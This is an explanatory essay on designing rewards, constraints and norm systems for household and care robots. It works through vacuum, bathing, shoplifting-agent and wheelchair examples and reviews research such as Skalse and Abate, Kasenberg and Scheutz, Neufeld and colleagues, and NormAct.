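A *threshold* makes a goal all-important up to some level and irrelevant beyond it. Suppose a vacuum cleaner runs in the evening while a baby sleeps. The parents want a quietness score of at least 4, because anything louder wakes the baby. Once the vacuum is that quiet, they want the floor as clean as possible.

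| Mode | Quietness | Cleanliness | Parents' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 6 | best |
| Night | 8 | 5 | second |
| Boost | 3 | 9 | worst |

With a weight of 1 on cleanliness and x on quietness, normal mode beats night mode only if 6 + 4x is more than 5 + 8x, so x must be below 0.25. Night mode beats boost only if 5 + 8x is more than 9 + 3x, so x must be above 0.8. No value of x meets both conditions, because the parents care a great deal about the step from 3 to 4 in quietness and not at all about the steps from 4 to 8, while a fixed weight adds the same amount to the score for each step.

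The exceptions are cases where the rule makes little difference. For example, if every policy satisfies the threshold, only the other goal matters, and an ordinary reward can express that goal.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Skalse and Abate note that their result resembles a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each person in a group, and the group as a whole, has a utility function and prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. He also assumed that if every individual is indifferent between two gambles, the group is too. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

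For a robot, the outcomes are whole histories, each person's utility is the return from their own reward, and the group's utility is the return from the combined reward. Harsanyi assumed a finite set of outcomes and considered every possible gamble over them. A robot can have infinitely many histories and can produce only some of the gambles, so Skalse and Abate's version isn't just a special case of Harsanyi's.

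Harsanyi's result gives weighted sums some support. If a family accepts his conditions, a weighted sum is the only consistent way to combine its members' wishes, and the exchange rate is unavoidable. But suppose a new routine scores exactly 5 for both people every time. The coin toss also averages 5 for each of them, so one of Harsanyi's conditions requires the family to be indifferent between the two. Anyone who minds that the coin toss ruins every bath for somebody will reject that condition.

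Harsanyi's theorem also does not determine the weights. If the daughter scored baths from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, the same weights would count her wishes twice as heavily, and the mathematics does not establish that one of her points means as much as one of her father's.

### A certain 5 or a chance of 11

A reward function can also fail to match people's preferences about risk. In an example from Skalse and Abate, one policy always earns 5, while another earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second averages 5.5, so a robot that maximises expected return chooses it. Someone who relies on the robot for a bath might well prefer the certain 5.

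Economists often describe such caution with a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. The square root of 5 is about 2.24, while the gamble's average square root is half of √11, or about 1.66, so the certain 5 now scores higher. If the robot made only one decision, the engineer could replace each reward with its square root.

This no longer works over a longer task, because the caution applies to the total. Suppose the robot has already earned 100 when it faces the same choice. The certain option gives √105, or about 10.25. The gamble gives the average of √111 and √100, or about 10.27, which is slightly better. The right choice depends on what the robot has earned so far, which a Markov reward can't reflect unless the state includes it.

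Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, their returns can differ only in scale and by an added constant. The proof holds for discount factors of 0.5 or more, which covers nearly all practical cases. So no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root of another's, unless the original return never varies. The condition is strong because conceivable histories include sequences that could never happen in a given home. In an environment where the robot never returns to an earlier state, an engineer with a full map can build a cautious reward, but it may be wrong in the next home. It is more practical to add the running total of reward to the state. Without discounting, the engineer can then reward each change in the total's square root.

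### Making one routine best

As with modal tasks, the theorem about combining goals concerns rankings of all policies. If an engineer only needs one policy to be best, and that policy has a fixed action for each state, a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for every other action is enough. An engineer who has already decided on the compromise wash can therefore write a reward that produces it, even though no weighted sum of the two people's scores would.

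To do this, the engineer has to know the right action in every state, which leaves the robot little to learn. The reward is also a poor way to rank the other policies, because it deducts 1 point both for one pause too many and for a hard scrub on broken skin.

### Is one reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In one of their examples, a kitchen robot whose only goal is cleanliness would have to recognise dirty utensils, remember where things are, predict mess from conversation, and encourage young children to make less of it. They ask what abilities a reward can produce, and they distinguish this from the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be expressed as a reward. But they do state that a single number can represent weighted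 combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. They regard learning with several objectives as a special case whose solutions usually don't carry over to other problems.

Their best evidence on trade-offs comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Go players have to balance territory they hold now against influence over the rest of the board. AlphaZero learned to do this without anyone specifying how much each should count. When people agree on the final goal, they may not need to weigh the lesser goals by hand, but the father and daughter have no final goal that they both accept.

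Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single reward is not enough. Besides the problem of dents, they note that a single number can't in general represent a priority ordering. They also reject the idea that the single reward is the general case, since one number is a list of scores with one entry. They argue that a robot that learns about each score separately can adapt almost immediately when people's priorities change, while a robot that has seen only the total has to learn again. They agree that a single reward may be enough for some abilities, such as imitation.

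They also argue from biology that animals have separate drives, such as hunger and thirst, and that the value of food depends on how hungry the animal is. This evidence is weaker, because a single reward can also depend on hunger if the state includes it.

The mathematical dispute depends partly on what counts as a reward. Silver and colleagues allow the environment to calculate the reward from everything that has happened so far, whereas Skalse and Abate's theorems cover Markov rewards. A reward program with memory could wait until each bath ends and then return the lower of the two people's scores, which would make the compromise the best option. It could handle caution about risk in a similar way. Silver and colleagues' claim about risk therefore holds for rewards with memory, but not for the Markov rewards that engineers usually write. Their phrase "weighted combinations of objectives"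 is still too narrow to cover the family's problem, and even a reward with memory can't rank a coin toss between the two routines above both of them.

For household robots, Vamplew and colleagues' more persuasive argument is about who decides how to trade one person's preferences against another's. Most engineers are not ethicists or lawyers, and they may not be responsible for the robot once it is in use. If they combine the father's comfort and the daughter's time into one number before training, the family never sees that choice. The family could object to the result, but the robot could report only that its action had the highest reward.

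### Keeping the scores apart

*Multi-objective learning* keeps a separate score for each goal and postpones the trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues recommend that the robot first learn a set of policies, each the best for some way of combining the scores. A person, or a rule that a person has approved, then selects one. The robot carries it out, and people review what happened.

In the bathing example, the robot would learn all three routines and show the family the table of scores. They might choose the compromise. If the daughter later changed jobs and no longer had to hurry, they could switch to the slow wash without retraining. If the father turned out to dislike a routine that the robot had scored highly for him, the robot would need more training to correct its estimate. If the family realised that nobody had scored privacy, the engineers would have to add it as a new goal.

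Vamplew and colleagues also propose that the robot recognise when it is unsure which trade-off people want, and then ask someone or shut down safely. They imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. Shutting down is sensible if the parrot is only flying about, but less so if it is heading for the machinery. A bathing robot would often be unable to rely on shutting down, since it can't safely do so while holding someone over a bath.

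Skalse and Abate outline a different method, in which people choose the rule before training and the robot learns one policy for it. The rule has to be smooth, so that small changes in the policy produce small changes in the score. For a worst-case goal, they suggest a "soft" minimum that gives most of the weight to whichever return is lower. The training algorithm can then raise this minimum by adjusting the policy step by step. They leave a full test to future work. The rule also uses average returns, so in the bathing example it would favour the coin toss, which averages 5 each, over the compromise. A family that cares about every bath would instead have to score each bath by its lower result.

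### Learning within limits

A more common approach in robotics is to maximise one goal and put limits on the others. A *constraint* is a limit that the policy must respect, kept apart from the quantity it maximises. Training usually works like this:

1. Define a cost separately from the reward, such as 1 whenever the contact force exceeds 15 newtons and 0 otherwise.
2. Choose a limit d for the average cost.
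3. Train the robot for a while to maximise return − λ × (cost − d), where λ is an adjustable weight called a *Lagrange multiplier*.
4. Measure the cost. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below, but never let it fall below zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the cost settles near or below the limit.

Suppose the robot may exceed 15 newtons at most 2% of the time but currently does so 10% of the time. If the algorithm changes λ by five times the difference, λ rises by 5 × 0.08 = 0.4. If the robot then becomes gentler and exceeds 15 newtons only 1% of the time, λ falls by 0.05. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this alternation between improving the policy and updating λ as a common way to solve such problems. The engineer doesn't have to guess the weight of the force penalty, because the algorithm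 adjusts it during training.

The robot still maximises a weighted sum at any one moment, though, which can have odd results. Suppose the parents' vacuum cleaner must keep its average quietness at 4 or above. At a weight of 0.8 on quietness, boost mode and night mode both score 11.4, and normal mode scores 9.2. A slightly lower weight would make the robot always use boost mode, and a slightly higher one night mode. The best way to satisfy the limit is to use boost mode on four evenings out of five and night mode on the fifth. That gives an average quietness of exactly 4 and an average cleanliness of 8.2, well above normal mode's 6, but it wakes the baby on every boost evening.

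The engineer can prevent this by counting the evenings on which quietness falls below 4 and setting the limit at zero. Boost mode then breaks the limit every time, so normal mode is best. It therefore matters whether a limit applies to an average or to each occasion.

In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested constrained learning on a real robot arm that had to push a gear onto a shaft and turn it until the teeth engaged. Their method adds a further penalty that grows with the square of any excess over the limit. One version also damps changes in the multiplier λ, which can otherwise overshoot and make the robot alternate between being too rough and too cautious. They set the force threshold at 15 newtons and aimed to exceed it less than 0.2% of the time. They trained the policies in simulation and ran them on the real arm without further training.

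| | No constraint | Constraint | Constraint with damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average peak force in successful trials (newtons) | 53.4 | 28.7 | 21.5 |
| Average time to finish (seconds) | 9.1 | 11.3 | 9.3 |

Over 20 real trials, the arm succeeded 80% of the time with the constraint and 30% without it. Both policies used neural networks of the same size, so network size does not explain the difference. Limiting force need not reduce success, perhaps because a robot that presses more gently is less likely to jam the gear.

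Even so, the average peak force was above 15 newtons in every column. The limit governed how often the force exceeded 15 newtons, not by how much, so these averages are consistent with it. But a patient told that a robot had a 15-newton limit would probably expect the force to stay below 15 newtons. Ding and colleagues call such constraints "soft" and note that real-world performance depends heavily on the simulator's accuracy. Some of their policies missed the limits even in simulation. On a simulated four-legged robot with three limits, only two of five training runs with damping clearly met all three.

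Penalties can still work well with people. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, trained a robot to pull a sleeve onto the arm of someone who keeps moving. The reward combined progress up the arm with a penalty for excessive force. In simulation, the robot covered 64% of the upper arm on average, against 37% for an earlier system that predicts the force of each action and discards any action above a limit. In a study with 12 people and 264 trials, the robot again dressed more of the arm than the earlier system, and participants rated it more comfortable.

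The two systems differed in more than the choice between a penalty and a limit, so their results are not a clean comparison of the two. The robot with the penalty had also practised on recordings of real people moving their arms, and the earlier system had not. Discarding actions at the last moment also differs from training a robot under a constraint, because the robot never learns a gentler way to do the job. Hao and colleagues also used a limit, stopping any trial in which the force exceeded 18 newtons. The penalty encouraged the robot to be gentle, and the cut-off protected the participants if it wasn't. For a robot that touches people, combining the two seems more sensible than relying on either alone.

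### Who chooses the limits

Training can find the weight that satisfies a force limit, but someone has to choose the limit. Ding and colleagues chose 15 newtons themselves, and Hao and colleagues based their 18 newtons on earlier research. These limits are reasonable for an experiment, but in a home they would determine how much discomfort one person has to accept for a faster or more thorough job.

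Limits do have the advantage that people can understand them more easily than weights. A resident can't be expected to know whether a force penalty should have a weight of 0.05 or 0.1, but he can say that he wants no more than ten minutes in the water. People can also use the multiplier to estimate how much a limit on one preference lowers performance on the other. In the vacuum cleaner example with an average limit, λ settles at 0.8, so raising the required quietness from 4 to 5 would lower the average cleanliness by 0.8, from 8.2 to 7.4. The parents can then decide whether the extra quietness is worth the loss of cleanliness.

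Sometimes no policy satisfies everybody's limits. If the father insists on at least 15 minutes for his bath and the daughter on at most 10, a 12-minute bath breaks both limits, and both multipliers keep rising as long as training continues. Ding and colleagues prove that their method works when at least one policy meets every limit. When none does, either the father or the daughter must relax a limit, and someone other than the robot has to decide which.

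## Social and moral norms

People also expect a robot to follow some rules every time, such as knocking on the bathroom door or leaving other people's belongings alone. Engineers usually try to enforce such a rule by subtracting points each time the robot breaks it. The robot then breaks the rule whenever doing so gains more points than it loses.

### The shoplifting agent

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe an agent in a shop that can pick up a trinket, put it down, pay for it or leave. The trinket is worth 60 to the agent and costs 30. If the agent leaves without paying, there is some chance p that the shop catches it, which costs the agent 100. A caught thief keeps the trinket. Apart from a small charge for time spent in the shop, the returns are:

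buying: 60 − 30 = 30

stealing: 60 − 100p

Stealing yields more reward than buying whenever p, the probability of being caught, is below 0.3. If the shop took the trinket back from a caught thief, the threshold would fall to about 0.19. If the agent couldn't afford the trinket, stealing would still yield more reward than leaving without it whenever p was below 0.6.

The state records whether the agent has paid, so memory is not the problem here. The engineer could raise the penalty for being caught, but it has to exceed 30/p, where p is the chance of being caught. If the shop catches one thief in a hundred, that means more than 3,000. Penalising the theft itself, whether or not anyone notices, would be better. With a penalty of 100 per theft, the agent buys the trinket. But it would still steal a coat that costs 150 and is worth 180, since stealing it earns 80 and buying it earns 30.

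A scalar reward can lead a care robot to trade a person's privacy against waiting time. Suppose the robot loses 2 points for entering a bathroom without an answer and 0.1 points for each second it waits at the door. If it can predict how long people take to answer, it will wait for anyone who needs less than 20 seconds and walk in on everyone else. The people it walks in on will mostly be those who move slowly or hear badly, who are also most likely to need a care robot.

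If an engineer knows the most a robot could ever gain by breaking a rule, setting the penalty above that amount makes obedience the best policy, provided the robot can always avoid breaking the rule. But robots also break rules by accident. If the penalty for walking in on someone is 10,000 points and the robot mistakenly detects an answer once in a thousand visits, it loses an average of 10 points per visit and may stop visiting the bathroom.

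### What else people expect of a norm

Arnold and colleagues mainly criticise the idea that a machine could learn ethics by watching people and inferring their rewards. A machine that watched a shoplifter would learn to shoplift. But most of their argument also applies to rewards that an engineer writes by hand. They argue that people judge an action by the intention and reasons behind it, the norms that apply, and what the agent could have done instead, and that people expect the agent to be able to account for its choice. Including more information in the robot's state can capture some of these factors.

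It can supply the order of events. In a household version of one of their examples, a robot carries linen through a hall between a laundry room and a bedroom. Each time it leaves one room, it must go through the hall to the other without turning back. If the state is only the robot's current room, a robot that always turns towards the bedroom breaks this rule on every trip after the first, and one that chooses at random breaks it half the time. As with "vacuum, then mop", no Markov reward over that state makes the correct behaviour better than all the alternatives.

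Again, recording in the state which room the robot has just left solves the problem. Arnold and colleagues call this "moral splitting" because it divides one state into two that differ only in their morally relevant history.

If the state records that the robot has heard someone fall, the reward function can remove the penalty for entering without knocking. The robot will then enter when it should, but it still can't explain why. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a robot standing in a queue. Asked what it is doing, it might describe what it has learned queueing is, say that it wants a ticket, or explain how queues work. Each answer requires a record that connects the robot's action to a purpose or a rule, and a sum of rewards doesn't contain one.

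It is harder for a reward function to account for what the robot could have done instead. A robot that leaves someone alone in the bath to help a resident who has fallen may have done the right thing if no carer was nearby, but not if it could have called one. The engineer could add an entry for "carer within call", but would have to foresee every alternative that might matter. A robot trained by Q-learning also estimates the value of actions it didn't take, but each estimate is a single total. If the total is 13 for staying and 14 for leaving, the difference could come from the resident's safety or from the robot's battery, and the totals don't show which.

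Adding information to the state cannot make a robot accountable. An accountable robot must answer questions about what it did, accept correction and change course before a mistake gets worse. So Arnold and colleagues' case against rewards is strongest for the order of events, where they have a proof, but the remedy for that problem is also well understood. Their other points mainly show that a robot needs more than good behaviour, which doesn't mean that a reward can't produce good behaviour.

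One proposal is to write norms in logic and let the robot maximise its reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. In a small grid example, a norm forbids the robot from going to a nearby goal with a high reward, so it travels to another goal. In the shop, a rule against leaving with unpaid goods would hold regardless of the coat's price or the chance of being caught. This works well as long as the robot can obey all its norms at once.

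### Suspending a norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, consider a robot that can't. It vacuums two rooms while a person wanders between them making messes. They write its norms in LTL, where G means "always" and U means "until", and give each norm a weight. In slightly simplified form, the norms are:

| Norm | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G clean | 1 |
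| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | G(¬talk U ¬speaking) | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | G ¬damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them get injured | G ¬injured | 40,000 |

An obvious goal would be to maximise the probability of obeying every norm. But no robot can keep the rooms clean at every moment if someone keeps making messes, so this probability is zero for every policy, and the robot has no reason to prefer one policy to another. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot suspend norms temporarily:

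1. Software turns each formula into a small memory, much like a reward machine, that tracks the norm.
2. At every step, the robot chooses an ordinary action and also chooses, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it. Suspending a norm leaves its memory unchanged, as if that step hadn't happened.
3. Each suspension costs the norm's weight, discounted by γ for each step of delay.
4. The robot computes the plan with the lowest expected total cost.

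Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this in four simulated scenarios with γ = 0.99. In the simplest, the robot has only the cleaning norm and occasionally stops cleaning to recharge, because a flat battery would force it to suspend the norm forever, for a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The other three scenarios involve conflicts between norms.

| Scenario | Cost of leaving the mess | Cost of vacuuming it | Plan |
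|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but dries in three steps | 2.97 | 200 | wait, and clean elsewhere if needed |
| Broken glass, with no way to warn the person | at least 5,001 | 200 | vacuum it and accept the damage |
| Broken glass, and a person on the phone whom the robot can warn | 103.96 | 200 | interrupt the call and leave the glass |

For the puddle, three steps of dirty floor carry a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97. When the robot can't warn anyone, the person has a 12.5% chance of walking into the glass at each step, so leaving it for even one step carries an average penalty of 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. When the robot can warn the person, there is an 80% chance that they are still on the phone when it arrives, so the average penalty for interrupting them is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds a penalty of 100.

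These plans are mostly sensible, and because the norms stay separate, the robot has a record of which one it suspended. That should make its choices easier to explain than a total reward would. Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the weights themselves to rank the norms by importance, so the simulation demonstrates a way to resolve conflicts but doesn't show that the weights match anyone's morals.

The weights also bring back trade-offs between norms. If a hazard would disappear by itself after one step, the robot would leave it alone to avoid damaging itself whenever the chance of someone getting hurt was below about 0.5%, because the expected penalty at that probability is 1 + 40,000 × 0.005, or roughly 200. The robot's choice also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 200 instead of 100, and the robot would vacuum it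 up without warning anyone. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable.

*Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), a companion paper on learning the weights from demonstrations, also concedes that the method's penalties depend mainly on how long a violation lasts, and that this is probably wrong for real moral norms. A robot that photographed a private letter in one step would receive about a tenth of the penalty given to one that spent ten steps reading it.

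The method also scales badly. Four norms give 16 combinations of norms to keep or suspend at each step, and twenty give more than a million. Like Abel and colleagues' algorithm for finding rewards, the method needs all the transition probabilities in advance.

### Duties that arise after a breach

Some duties, such as apologising for walking in on someone or sweeping up a broken cup, apply only once the robot has failed in another duty. Logicians call them *contrary-to-duty obligations*. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet isn't full, to place an order.

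Such duties are common in law. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) cites a provision under which the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw an organisation's official designation if the organisation stops meeting the requirements for it.

LTL handles order in time well but has trouble with these duties. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni first prove that no LTL formula can represent an obligation itself. Suppose a formula meant "you must knock" and was true of exactly the histories that comply. Its negation would then mean "you needn't knock". Nobody can violate a permission, so every history complies with "you needn't knock", including those in which the robot knocks. Those histories would satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is impossible.

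An engineer can still use LTL to describe the histories in which nobody breaks a norm. This works for many norms, including those with exceptions, but it fails for duties that follow a breach. An example is the rule "if you enter without knocking, apologise", which applies only after someone breaks the rule "knock before you enter". Neufeld and colleagues consider a strict standard, under which the robot must never break any rule, and a lenient one, under which it may break a rule if it then does what the breach requires.

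| What the robot does | Strict standard | Lenient standard | What people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knocks | satisfied | satisfied | best |
| Walks in and apologises | violated | satisfied | worse |
| Walks in and doesn't apologise | violated | violated | worst |

Under the strict standard, the duty to apologise makes no difference, because a robot that walks in has violated the formula whether or not it apologises. The lenient standard makes the duty to knock irrelevant, since the robot may walk in every time as long as it always apologises. Neufeld and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known puzzle in which people ought not to kill but, if they do, ought to kill gently. The lenient standard would permit any number of killings, as long as each was gentle. A formula that is either true or false can sort the three histories into only two groups, but people want to distinguish all three.

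Neufeld and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a computer game. A merchant collects wood and ore in a forest and carries them to market, and bandits attack in certain areas. The merchant should avoid those areas but, if attacked, should hand over its goods instead of fighting. Under the strict standard, the merchant can't leave home, because the only way out leads through a bandit area. Under the lenient one, its most profitable route goes through both bandit areas, including one it could have avoided. Neufeld and colleagues worked out these routes by hand from the formulas, because the software for enforcing the formulas during learning was still under development.

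*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) describes a program called a normative supervisor, which produced the intended behaviour. In each state, a theorem prover removes the actions that would break a norm. If no action is left, the supervisor offers the "lesser evil". Because the supervisor checks one state at a time, it can't steer the robot away from trouble several steps ahead. Running a theorem prover while the robot acts also takes computing time.

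### Separate penalties for separate breaches

Another remedy returns to penalties but gives each norm its own. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) had already suggested grading penalties by how much of a set of norms the agent violates. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) uses a separate LTL formula for each kind of violation and attaches a penalty to it. The merchant loses 5 points for entering a bandit area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods during an attack. It learns to hand over its goods in the bandit area it has to cross and to avoid the other one.

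With the same penalties for walking in and for not apologising, the three histories at the bathroom door would score 0, −5 and −125, which is the order people want. The program also has to reset its memory after each breach, or a robot that has walked in once loses no more points by doing it again. An exception can be a bonus that cancels the penalty, such as 5 points for entering without knocking after someone has fallen.

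Rewarding a robot for obeying a norm, instead of punishing it for disobeying, can train it to do nothing. A rule such as "if you enter, knock first" is satisfied whenever the robot isn't entering, so a robot rewarded for compliance can earn points by standing in the corridor.

Neufeld and colleagues work through an example in which the merchant may not cut wood and earns r points for every step in which it complies. With γ = 0.9, r has to be above 103 for obeying to yield more reward than cutting wood and carrying it to market. But r has to be below 60 for finishing the journey to yield more reward than lingering among the bandits and collecting r at every step, so no value of r satisfies both conditions. Penalties avoid this problem because the merchant gains nothing from steps in which the norm doesn't apply.

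They set the penalties of 5 and 120 by trial and error, though, and a robot will still break a norm when following it would lose more points than the penalty. If the care robot loses 6 points by waiting for an answer, it will walk in and apologise every time. In later work, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan treat each norm as a separate objective and rank the norms. An algorithm then calculates how large each penalty must be. They explain in a summary on AIhub, *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), that an agent that learns the best policy is guaranteed to violate the norms as little as possible, with the highest-ranked norms taking priority.

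In one test, reaching the market before a deadline ranked above avoiding danger. The agent entered a dangerous area once, because it had no other way to leave home, and then avoided another that would have brought it more resources.

This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem that a single reward over the same states can't reproduce a priority ordering, because the theorem is about ranking every policy and the guarantee covers only the best one. The guarantee doesn't apply to a robot that is still learning or that never finds the best policy. Somebody also has to rank the norms, and a drawback of a strict ranking is that even a trivial breach of a high-ranked norm outweighs any number of serious breaches of norms below it.

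The evidence so far comes from small games. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) have adapted the penalties to neural networks, which a robot with cameras would need.

### Norms that nobody mentions

Engineers can write penalties only for the norms they think of. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether modern AI models, which are trained on a great deal of text about manners, would supply the missing norms when controlling a robot. It used 550 simulated household and street scenes covering eleven everyday tasks. In every scene, the planner could reach its goal either politely or rudely, and the instruction didn't mention the norm. For example, a planner told to fetch a toy from a pickup point could see people queuing there.

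The planners were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, general-purpose AI models that now have stronger successors. Each received an image from the robot's viewpoint and chose from a fixed list of actions, such as waiting, asking or taking an object. Each scene came in three versions, one with no hint, one that named a general kind of norm ("please follow traffic rules"), and one that stated the rule itself ("use the crosswalk").

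Without a hint, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. The table shows how hints changed the results, averaged over the three planners. Its last two rows give the share of all trials that failed for each reason.

| | No hint | Kind of norm named | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the norm | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| Followed the norm and reached the goal | 20.3% | 34.5% | 50.6% |
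| Failed to recognise the norm | 47.3% | 32.8% | 12.5% |
| Sacrificed the norm or the goal for the other | 6.8% | 18.0% | 21.9% |

Even when the instruction stated the rule, the planners failed to both follow it and complete the task about half the time. The clearest case is a task in which a lost planner has to ask someone for directions without interrupting a conversation. Stating the rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the planner both complied and completed the task fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of the trials with the rule stated, the planner did not interrupt the conversation but failed to complete its task.

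The planners could often work out the right norm once they were given the relevant facts of a scene, whereas adding general knowledge of manners helped little. When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro relevant entries from a collection of about 150,000 social norms, its compliance rose only from 21.6% to 24.5%. When they instead described the relevant facts of the scene, such as people standing in a line, without stating any rule, compliance rose to 67.1%.

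Some of the norms are debatable, which probably makes the planners look worse than they are. In one task, a friend asks a visitor to help find a ball, which is in a bedroom with an open door. The benchmark requires permission to enter the bedroom, so the planners almost never passed without a hint. Many guests would take the friend's request as permission. Zhao and colleagues also caution that the norms aren't universal, and that the simulated scenes leave out long interactions and the difficulties of controlling a real robot.

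*NormAct* shows how many norm violations a measure of task success can miss. In 779 of the 1,650 trials without a hint, the planner reached its goal but broke the norm. A reward with a term only for the goal would give all 779 trials the maximum score. These planners don't learn from a hand-written reward, however, so *NormAct* doesn't measure how well such rewards work.

### A bag that may contain cigarettes

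The norm that a robot should follow its user's instructions sometimes conflicts with the user's safety. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical care home resident called Mohammed, who has breathing problems and depression. He misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks a robot to help him relax by fetching his bag from another room, and the bag may contain cigarettes. Bringing it could harm his lungs, but refusing could worsen his depression.

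An engineer could assign a reward of 3 for doing what Mohammed asks and a penalty of 10 for bringing him cigarettes. The robot would fetch the bag if it estimated the chance that the bag held cigarettes at below 30%, and refuse otherwise. This reward doesn't account for the fact that the bag belongs to Mohammed, and a gentle refusal scores the same as a humiliating one.

Paster and colleagues propose a procedure modelled on guide dogs, whose trainers teach them to disobey unsafe commands. The robot keeps some permanent objectives, such as the resident's health, and infers what he wants now and how he plans to get it. If his plan conflicts with its permanent objectives, the robot looks for a way to resolve the conflict, such as suggesting an alternative or refusing. In their example, the robot offers Mohammed chewing gum that is already in the room. When he insists on the bag, it concludes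 that he wants to smoke, declines, and suggests meditating or talking to a nurse. It might tell a visitor who made the same request only that smoking isn't allowed.

This has advantages over a single penalty because the robot can offer alternatives and explain its refusal. But its conclusion about the bag is weak. Paster and colleagues point out that Mohammed might want his phone, and the robot could ask him. They also acknowledge that their procedure assumes he shares the robot's concern for his health, when he might prefer to smoke. They leave the robot's designers to decide when disobedience is justified, and the procedure gives no guidance when several people have conflicting wishes.

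Explaining a refusal can create another conflict. If the robot won't fetch something because it belongs to another resident, an honest explanation might reveal that resident's private information.

Paster and colleagues describe tests of the procedure but don't report running them. In one, two volunteers would play a video game as the resident and the robot, and the researchers would measure how quickly they resolved each request and how satisfied the volunteer playing the resident was. This could help find polite ways to refuse. But a volunteer playing Mohammed loses nothing when the robot keeps the bag, so the game would be a poor test of whether the robot should have refused him.

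## Penalties that work in one place and fail in another

A penalty that suits one person or building can be wrong for another. For example, the rewards for robots that help people get around depend on the user's strength, their preferred speed and the floor surface.

### A wheelchair that responds to heart rate

Zahid, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *PulseRide*, describe a manual wheelchair with two added motors. The user pushes and steers, and every two seconds a learned policy switches the motors on or off. The aim is moderate exercise, since powered chairs leave people inactive and constant pushing injures their shoulders. In slightly simplified form, the reward for each two-second step is:

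| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Heart rate moderate | up to 1.2 |
| Heart rate moderate, but the motors are on when the chair is already fast | below 0 |
| Heart rate somewhat high and the chair not fast | below −0.4 |
| Heart rate too low or far too high, or speed far too high | −1.2, and the attempt ends |

Each user has their own zone limits. Before training, they push the chair for 135 seconds at different levels of effort, and software calculates their heart rate and speed limits. These limits stay the same on every floor. The other numbers, such as the 1.2, are the same for every user.

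Each user then trained the policy for 20 minutes on a slate floor and tested it on slate and on carpet, where pushing is harder. The table shows the share of time users' heart rates were in the moderate zone.

| | Slate | Carpet |
|---|---|---|
| PulseRide | 85.6% | 73.15% |
| Manual wheelchair | 72% | 42.8% |

Zahid and colleagues conclude that the policy generalises well to carpet. The comparison with the manual chair supports this, since PulseRide's figure fell by 12 points and the manual chair's by 29. But the share of time PulseRide users spent slightly above the moderate zone doubled, from 13.1% to 26.2%. All ten users were also aged 19 to 30 and had no disabilities. After some spinal injuries, the heart no longer speeds up normally with effort, so heart-rate limits could be misleading for some of the people who most need the chair.

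The penalty for failure could encourage the wrong behavior in a different building. Suppose the user's heart rate stays somewhat high on a long ramp even with the motors on. The robot would lose more than 7 points over a full training attempt of 20 steps. If it left the motors off until the user's heart rate passed the upper limit, it would lose 1.2 points for the failure and nothing afterward. A robot trained on that ramp could therefore learn to exhaust its user. This incentive probably matters little on an indoor slate floor, where the motors can usually bring the heart rate down.

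### Numbers that suit one user or one room

Many other mobility rewards use one number for everybody. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) sets a target speed of 0.9 metres a second, based on what felt comfortable. The speed reward is exp(−(v − 0.9)² / 0.3²), where v is the forward speed the policy chooses. If a handler prefers 0.5 metres a second, leading at that speed earns only 0.17 out of 1, so this term trains the robot to lead at nearly twice the handler's preferred speed.

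*A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers* (2026) describes an artificial-leg reward that divides each error by the range found in able-bodied walking. This puts knee and ankle errors on the same scale, but it makes able-bodied walking the standard for someone who may walk comfortably in another way. In *ChairNav*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) list distance from the kerb and comfortable speed among the ways wheelchair users differ on pavements.

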